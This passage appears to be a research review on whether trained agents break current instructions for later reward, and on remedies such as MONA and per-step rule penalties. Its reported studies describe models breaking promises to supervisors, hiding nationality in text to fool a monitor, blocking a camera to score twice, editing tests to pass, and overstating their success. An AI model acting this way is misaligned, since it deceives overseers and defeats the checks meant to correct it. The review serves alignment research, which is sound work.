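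Within that limit, the incentivized episode can be longer than you would expect from the algorithm. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 Krueger and colleagues gave agents a choice like the earlier one, between taking a reward today and giving a larger one to the next day's agent. They trained the agents using Q-learning set to ignore reward from later days. Some agents learned to take the reward, but others cooperated almost 90% of the time.

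Carlsmith's explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. If an agent has been cooperating, it often receives a reward today because it cooperated yesterday. That reward raises the average for cooperating, even though today's cooperation didn't cause it. So engineers who train the courier's wait and deliveries as separate episodes can't be sure they have removed the incentive to leave early unless they test for it.

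Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share reward with the current one, even if they come from several transcripts. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, the report is a separate episode.

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a reward-seeker would stop caring about reward at that boundary. The argument that it would stop is that a model that hid a violation to protect the reward for an earlier task would lose reward for its report, so training would discourage it from pursuing reward beyond the report's. But if episodes never affect one another, training doesn't discourage a model from caring about reward in later episodes. Training on a short episode can also produce a longer-term goal. Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to want as many gold coins as possible over all time, although training rewarded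 only those it collected within ten minutes.

A goal limited to the episode may also change after training. Redwood Research warns that one copy of a model might adopt a longer-term aim during deployment and pass it to others through shared memory. At the end of a shift, if the courier cared only about reward from that shift, it would have no reason to disobey a final order to return undelivered parcels to the dock, but if it also cared about tomorrow's reward, it might leave them near tomorrow's addresses.

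*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) shows how hard it is to answer this question from behaviour. The test used *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved during training. A prompt asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a stray field in the text hinted that the other kind would earn reward. Late checkpoints followed the hint more often than early ones or the released o3 did. They followed it when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so they weren't simply copying any hint.

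The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that the developers didn't want this, or that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. This looks like a habit. But the threat was of review, not lost reward, and in some runs the model reasoned that it was a bluff, so the model could still have been seeking reward.

One commenter on these results argued that a model with long-term aims would have avoided such an obvious violation, so the late checkpoint was probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The test's author replied that the model might have expected no serious consequences from being caught, and that nobody could yet tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

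### Changing what a model believes about its reward

A model may not believe what a prompt says about reward, or may treat the statement as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing the models' beliefs through training. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It had four steps:

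1. Describe a fictional world in which the *grader*, the automated program that scores a model's work in training, prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model turn the description into about 4,600 documents for each party, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
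4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The opposing party was needed because models inferred one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

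Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The opposing party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. If R is how often a copy shows a style, the researchers measured the gap

logit R(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − logit R(grader doesn't, other party does),

where logit R = log[R/(1 − R)]. This scale keeps differences visible when a style is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

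Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests the later checkpoints weren't merely better at absorbing documents, which should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises.

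They then tested a choice closer to disobedience. To get permission to start a coding task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per figure:

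| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model acting purely from habit wouldn't respond this way, and neither would one that valued only finishing the task. In a second test, which pressured models to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly than the early one.

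Two checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and the measurement mostly identified the right party. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing tests. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

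This test comes close to showing a model disobeying an instruction for later reward, because the promise works like a standing constraint and the model breaks it before its finished code is scored. But the documents changed which behaviour the grader preferred, not the amount or timing of later reward. A model could break the promise because it recalls that graders favour finished work, without predicting the rest of the episode.

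The method also can't show why a model tries to please the grader. The model could be pursuing reward for its own sake, or to keep training from removing some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by members of the same team, states that the results fit both explanations but that current models probably have no ulterior motive.

A model that shows no gap could still be a reward-seeker, because models that could state the grader's preference when asked often failed to use it during longer tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare them with the originals to check. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the checkpoints had none of the safety training that the released o3 received.

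### How much habit still explains

A model that seeks reward in these tests may still act out of habit in everyday use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The model may have learned this as a narrow trick and may never consider what earns reward.

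*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) argues that much of what users complain about comes from "reward-instilled reflexes" rather than "flexible reward-pursuit". Its example is Anthropic's Opus models, which tend to make their work look more successful than it is. According to the essay, a user can easily get Opus to recognise that this is unwelcome but can hardly get it to stop. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even to satisfy a careless judge of the user's satisfaction, should adapt. One of the researchers behind the belief test objected that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. The essay's author agreed but maintained that reflexes better explain the everyday problems.

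Anthropic has some evidence for a mixture of the two. A comment on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which researchers suppressed the models' internal signals of being graded. The models then earned less reward in training environments and less often showed some behaviours that graders favour, so those behaviours depended partly on awareness of the grader. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

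### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment could separate anticipation of later reward from repetition of rewarded behavior in an agent whose instructions change during an episode. A language model would control a simulated courier that is told to wait at the dock and then deliver parcels. Waiting would earn 1 point, and leaving early would allow two extra deliveries. Before each shift, an accurate notice would give the number of points a parcel earns that day. The order to wait would appear at every step, with a statement that it takes priority over points, to make it less likely that a violation is due to forgetting or ambiguity.

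Researchers would train several copies of the model in each of two groups, without discounting. In the main group, a parcel would earn either 0.2 or 2 points, so leaving early would add 0.4 or 4 points from parcels and would raise the total reward only on high-value days. The comparison group would get the same notices and orders, but the simulation would return the robot to the dock at the end of every wait, so later reward could not explain any early departures in that group.

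The researchers would then stop training and test the main group with parcel values it had never seen. A courier that weighed later reward against present reward should start leaving when a parcel earns more than 0.5 points. If the notice raised the reward for waiting to 2, that threshold should rise to 1 point. A habit of leaving whenever parcels are valuable might also produce a threshold, but that threshold should not change with the reward for waiting.

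In the decisive test, researchers would announce, for the first time, that a crew will carry the robot back to the dock before deliveries begin. Deliveries would still happen and earn points, but leaving early would no longer increase either. Couriers that anticipate the result of leaving should now stay, while those that leave out of habit should still go. To find out whether the couriers that stayed valued the points or the deliveries, researchers could announce on another day that the robot will keep its head start but deliveries will earn nothing. A courier that seeks reward should then wait at the dock, while one that values deliveries should leave early.

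## Which changes to training keep an agent on its current instruction?

Engineers can make obedience earn more than disobedience either by removing the credit for later reward (myopic training) or by penalizing the violation (a path penalty). Both have worked in small experiments. Myopic training requires someone who can judge a single step well, and a path penalty requires a rule that a program can check.

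### Instruction followers trained on immediate reward

Researchers have trained instruction followers on immediate reward for years, mostly because it made learning easier. In *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, Suhr and Artzi (2018) gave an agent five instructions in a row, each with its own goal state. For example, the agent might have to pour one beaker of coloured liquid into another and then mix the result. It received a reward of 1 for stopping at the current instruction's goal, a penalty of 1 for stopping anywhere else, and a small reward or penalty for each action that moved it closer to or further from that goal. Because the change in distance already showed whether an action led towards the goal, training could maximise the reward for the next action alone. An action that helped only with a later instruction earned no reward.

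Suhr and Artzi's agent completed 62.7% of the five-instruction beaker sequences, while a policy-gradient method trained on the total reward of each run completed none. This gap came from exploration rather than obedience: the early steps of most beaker tasks only remove liquid, so the policy-gradient agent learned never to add any. Suhr and Artzi avoided this by looking up the reward for every possible action in each state. Another method that used immediate reward, but only for the action taken, completed 25.7%. On a set of picture puzzles where no type of action dominated the early steps, the policy-gradient method completed 54.9%, close to their agent's 62.4%.

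*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) replaced the distance measure with feedback from live users. A person and an agent collected matching sets of cards in a shared virtual world. The person typed instructions and pressed a button to approve or disapprove of the agent's actions as it moved. Training turned each press into a reward for the action just before it, extended that reward up to eight steps back to earlier actions that had received no feedback, and set γ to 0. The agent saw only its current instruction and got no credit in training for the pair's final score.

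Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, covering 46,573 instructions, the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. About 3.7 points of that gain came from users adapting to the agent, since the original version scored 70.4% when Suhr and Artzi brought it back at the end. The share of instructions in which the agent picked up cards it should have left alone fell from 11.4% to 4.6%. The study shows that immediate reward can teach an agent to follow instructions. But Suhr and Artzi did not train a version on the game score for comparison, so we don't know whether reward for the whole game would have taught the agent to disobey instructions.

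### How MONA works

A user who watches every move can often tell where a move is leading. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a general training method on that ability. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method handles each step of an episode separately:

1. The agent takes one step, such as a single action or one turn of a conversation.
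2. An overseer, which may be a person or a model trained to stand in for one, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training adds this approval to any reward that the environment gives for the step itself.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that sum alone, and passes no later reward back to it.

If rᵢ is the environment's reward at step i and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, the two methods maximise

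ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Even if the agent knows that a forbidden step would lead to more reward later, it gets no extra reward in training for taking that step unless the overseer approves of it.

The agent can still follow plans that take many steps. If an overseer can see that charging the courier's battery now will help with tomorrow's round, the overseer's approval teaches the courier to charge. But the agent can't learn a plan whose value the overseer could recognize only from its results.

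### Loans, software tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

The loan setting is the closest match to an agent disobeying its current instruction for a later reward. Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducts points for any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application based only on its rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Secretly encoding the nationality in the rewritten text therefore brings no reward in the first step but substantially increases the reward in the second.

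With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given identical finances, a summary for a Welsh applicant described a low ratio of debt to income, while one for an English applicant stressed how little money was left over. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its penalties averaged less than 0.002 out of 1. The model's accuracy fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the original applications, so its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

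Both arms used the same task, rewards and starting model, and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted towards the rewriting. This is unusually direct evidence that later reward can teach a model to defeat the purpose of its current job. Each arm had five training runs. However, the episodes had only two steps, and the data made cheating earn far more reward than it usually would.

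In the second setting, the same model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The tests are rewarded for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass, and then wrote poor code. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. Writing an easy test breaks no stated rule, so this result is further from disobedience than the loan result.

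The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. In 2026 an independent researcher returned to this setting. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the first two rows below from data that DeepMind had released, and added the third from new training runs:

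| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with approval calculated from the intended behaviour | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer used two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to cheating. The difference between the two served as approval. The resulting agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

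### What happens when the overseer judges badly

Removing credit for later rewards without supplying a good approval signal makes an agent short-sighted. Loussouarn and colleagues trained phase specialists without an approval signal, and these agents usually ended up cut off from the next phase's goal. Hudson argues that MONA only partly makes up for this kind of loss.

An overseer with poor foresight can compensate by training the agent on rewards from a few more steps ahead and using approval only for consequences after that. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues found that the noisier the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to look to do its job. Looking further ahead also made it more likely to cheat by blocking the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the job without cheating when it looked ahead by an intermediate number of steps, but a designer who can't recognise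 the cheating would have trouble finding that range.

Letting the overseer see what happens next, the obvious remedy for poor foresight, brings the problem back. In one version of the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make each decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the rewritten application. The trained model soon learned to sway the copy by adjusting the application's tone according to nationality. Their paper describes how a prediction market might unintentionally fail in the same way. Traders who noticed a hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and their forecast would serve as approval for hiding it.

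An overseer with perfect foresight may still approve of disobedience. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to collect, MONA with perfect optimisation produces the same policy as ordinary training. They offer this as proof that MONA can in principle be as capable as ordinary training, but this kind of approval would also lead the courier to leave the dock early again. An overseer who cares only about deliveries would approve of leaving, because it produces more of them. To prevent this, approval has to take into account the breach of the instruction as well as its consequences. Hudson's corrigibility transformation fails to keep the courier at the dock for a similar reason.

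MONA was also never meant to prevent violations in which a single step is bad in itself but looks good to the overseer. Such a step still earns approval, and an agent that can explain its actions has an incentive to explain them persuasively. In the programming setting, for instance, the model could cheat within the second step alone by writing code that just returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. For a language model that works for hours, a step might be one command or one reply, but if the whole job counts as one step, MONA removes no incentives.

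MONA's last drawback is that it can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. No human overseer would have approved of the move at the time, so MONA would probably not have taught it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the day, whose misbehaviour people could still detect and correct. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

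### A price on each violation

It is often easy to see that an agent has just broken a rule, although the long-run value of a step is hard to judge. *RLVP*, by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, builds on this difference. It is intended for agents that phone banks and settle bills on a person's behalf. For these agents, calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check is unacceptable even if the bill gets settled.

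Li and Shi use two separate channels of reward. The *outcome channel* scores the finished task, as in outcome-only training. In the *path channel*, a fixed program checks each action and the situation just before it. The program deducts λ from the action's reward if the action breaks a rule, and adds β if it meets an obligation, such as checking a precondition before making a change. Training rescales each channel separately before combining them, so that neither outweighs the other. Shen's penalty applied to the run as a whole and did not mark where the violation happened.

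The path channel also supplies a signal in cases where the outcome supplies none. GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. With O for the outcome and Φ for the path score, Li and Shi write the spread of rewards within a group as

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, O is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero and outcome-only training has nothing to learn from. The middle term remains as long as the attempts differ in how well they kept the rules.

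If eight attempts all fail and three of them break a rule with a penalty of 1, the usual formula gives those three an advantage of −1.29 in the path channel and the other five +0.77. The advantages are the same if all eight succeed. Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training on hard tasks, and groups in which every attempt succeeds are common near the end. In a set of file-handling tasks that the model rarely solved at first, it learned nothing from 65% of outcome-only updates, compared with 8% when a path channel rewarded progress and penalised broken rules.

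On practice tasks in system administration and customer service, the two channels together brought the share of episodes without a violation close to 100%, with task success still high. Li and Shi then moved to TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into a computer. The path channel penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. These are averages over five training runs of each kind, with a model of 4 billion parameters:

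| Measure | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and path channel |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

With the penalty, violations fell by more than 80% while the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so inactivity doesn't explain the drop. The difference in task success was smaller than the variation between runs. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would lower the success rate of a model that usually succeeds. Li and Shi did not test a highly capable model.

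Their results also bear less directly on the trade than Shen's do, because Li and Shi chose rules that don't determine whether the task succeeds. Many of the violations were therefore probably careless and earned no extra reward, and a modest penalty is enough to discourage an action that gains nothing. The evidence that a penalty also works when breaking the rule increases reward comes from Shen's API task.

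### Four rules for designing a penalty

A badly designed penalty can stop an agent from doing anything. Li and Shi trained a model of about 30 billion parameters to prove theorems, with a penalty for every faulty step and no reward for finishing. In all three runs its success rate fell to essentially zero, because the surest way to avoid a faulty step is not to attempt one. A courier that could only lose points, for leaving the dock too soon, would do best to stay there all day. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*, and they give four rules for avoiding it and related failures:

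1. Penalise particular actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent that loses points for unproductive steps can avoid the loss by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. When every attempt fails, the penalty may be the only signal in a group, and it can push the agent towards inaction before it has had any success to learn from.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies. A penalty on calling before an identity check tells the agent what to avoid, while a credit for the check tells it what to do instead.
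4. Make sure that the agent sometimes complies during training, and that it can't earn the credit by a trick.

Some of the evidence for these rules is uneven. Adding a credit for progress alongside the theorem-proving penalty prevented collapse in one of three runs. On the practice tasks, leaving out both the credits and a few demonstrations of good behaviour made the results unreliable from run to run, but that comparison doesn't separate their effects.

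The first half of the fourth rule has clearer support. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected document. If it skipped these steps, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, even when its prompt stated the rule, so training could never credit it for doing so. Every method that relied on reward alone failed completely. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to handle new examples perfectly.

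For the second half of the rule, Li and Shi replaced the checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. This judge caught every violation, and about 6% of the violations it flagged were false positives. But it was useless for training, since the agent committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 when the fixed program supplied the same penalties. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false positives rather than to the judge changing along with the agent.

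### Both remedies at the loading dock

The courier gains by leaving early when

γ^T · [V(break) − V(obey)] > F(obey) − F(break).

Myopic training sets γ to 0, so the left side disappears. A path penalty of λ leaves the left side as it was and adds λ to the right side. In the running example, staying earns 1 now and leaving adds 3 to the delivery income ten steps later, with γ at 0.99 under ordinary training. The table shows what each kind of training would credit to the step:

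| Training | Staying | Leaving early | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.71 | Leaves |
| Myopic, no approval | 1 | 0 | Stays |
| MONA, overseer counts only deliveries | 1 | 2.71 | Leaves |
| MONA, overseer gives no approval to a forbidden departure | 1 | 0 | Stays |
| Ordinary, penalty of 1 | 1 | 1.71 | Leaves |
| Ordinary, penalty of 2 | 1 | 0.71 | Stays |

If a head start is worth 3 and the checking program catches every early departure, the penalty has to exceed 1.71. If the program catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 3.43. If it catches all of them but a head start is worth 30, the penalty has to exceed 26.13. Whoever sets the penalty therefore needs a rough estimate of the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule. Myopic training doesn't require this estimate because it gives no weight to later gains, whatever their size.

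However, myopic training does not by itself teach the courier to obey. If the designer has attached no reward to waiting, staying and leaving both earn 0 in the present step, so the courier has no reason to prefer either. Even a tiny penalty for leaving would make it stay, whereas under ordinary training the penalty would have to exceed 2.71. The two remedies can therefore complement each other. Myopic training also needs approval or penalties along the way when the agent is otherwise rewarded only for the outcome, because without them it would learn almost nothing.

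A penalty preserves useful foresight better than myopic training does. While the courier waits, it could sort its parcels into delivery order without leaving the dock. If it is penalized for leaving but still gets full credit for later deliveries, it has a reason to sort them. A myopic courier would sort them only if an overseer approved of sorting.

The loan experiment gives some idea of how the remedies compare when a rule is hard to check. Both models faced a path penalty, because the monitor deducted points for mentioning nationality. The model trained with full credit for the later decision followed the rule literally but still conveyed the nationality, while the model trained without later credit did not convey it. The penalty itself, though, had little influence on either result. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality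 earned points, and the model with full credit still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

No published experiment has tested both remedies on the same task with an instruction that a later phase replaces. The choice between them depends mainly on what a developer can check. A program can check whether the courier has left the dock, whether a request exceeded its allowance or whether a report is out of date, and it can do so for millions of steps with almost no compute. But it can't detect whether the tone of a paragraph reveals a nationality. To prevent that, a developer needs either an overseer who would notice or training that gives the model no reason to reveal it.

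### An instruction that nobody foresaw

Suppose that during training a water main bursts and the operator radios the courier to keep off Mill Lane, a street that no engineer had thought about. The checking program has no rule for Mill Lane, so the courier can use the street without a penalty. An overseer can withhold approval as soon as the courier turns into the street, even if nobody wrote a rule beforehand, but only if the overseer knows about the order and understands it.

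Myopic training should also help against violations that the overseer hasn't imagined. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to make money and finds that it can do so by sending out malicious software. If a scanner blocks the software, ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward, because it wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. This would hold even if the overseer had never thought of compression. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the loan model's behaviour fits it.

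Li and Shi tested whether broader rules could extend the reach of penalties, using a simulated airline service desk where an agent has to decide which changes a customer wants and is entitled to. General rules, such as confirming before acting, made the agent stop acting within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this problem, but the agent did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone. It still had difficulty working out what each customer wanted, which no rule expressed. A model judging its own work identified failed conversations much better than the rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But when Li and Shi used its judgements as the training reward, the agent's performance fell to zero.

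That last result should also worry anyone who plans to use a model as the overseer in MONA. A judge that is good at finding violations afterwards may still be a poor source of reward, because the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. Li and Shi's judge was the same small model as the agent, so a stronger judge might do better.

A program could also turn each new instruction into a check. Li and Shi found all their penalties by hand and leave discovering rules automatically as an open problem. Shen took a step toward this with an automated system that invents new kinds of workflow and the checks for them. Seven of 24 requests produced a workflow that passed verification. Writing a check for a plain order like "keep off Mill Lane" should be easier than inventing a whole workflow, but a program would still be unable to write one for orders such as "don't upset the customer."

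If the order comes only after training has finished, neither remedy acts on it directly, so whether the agent obeys depends on what it learned from other instructions. Shen's penalty-trained model carried some of its caution over to unfamiliar rules, though less so when breaking them was rewarded. There is no comparable evidence for MONA, whose published experiments tested agents on the kinds of task they had trained on. After training, a developer can still change how people supervise the agent. In Lee and colleagues' study, a user who kept asking for reasons reduced violations without any retraining, and that user could have asked about Mill Lane too.
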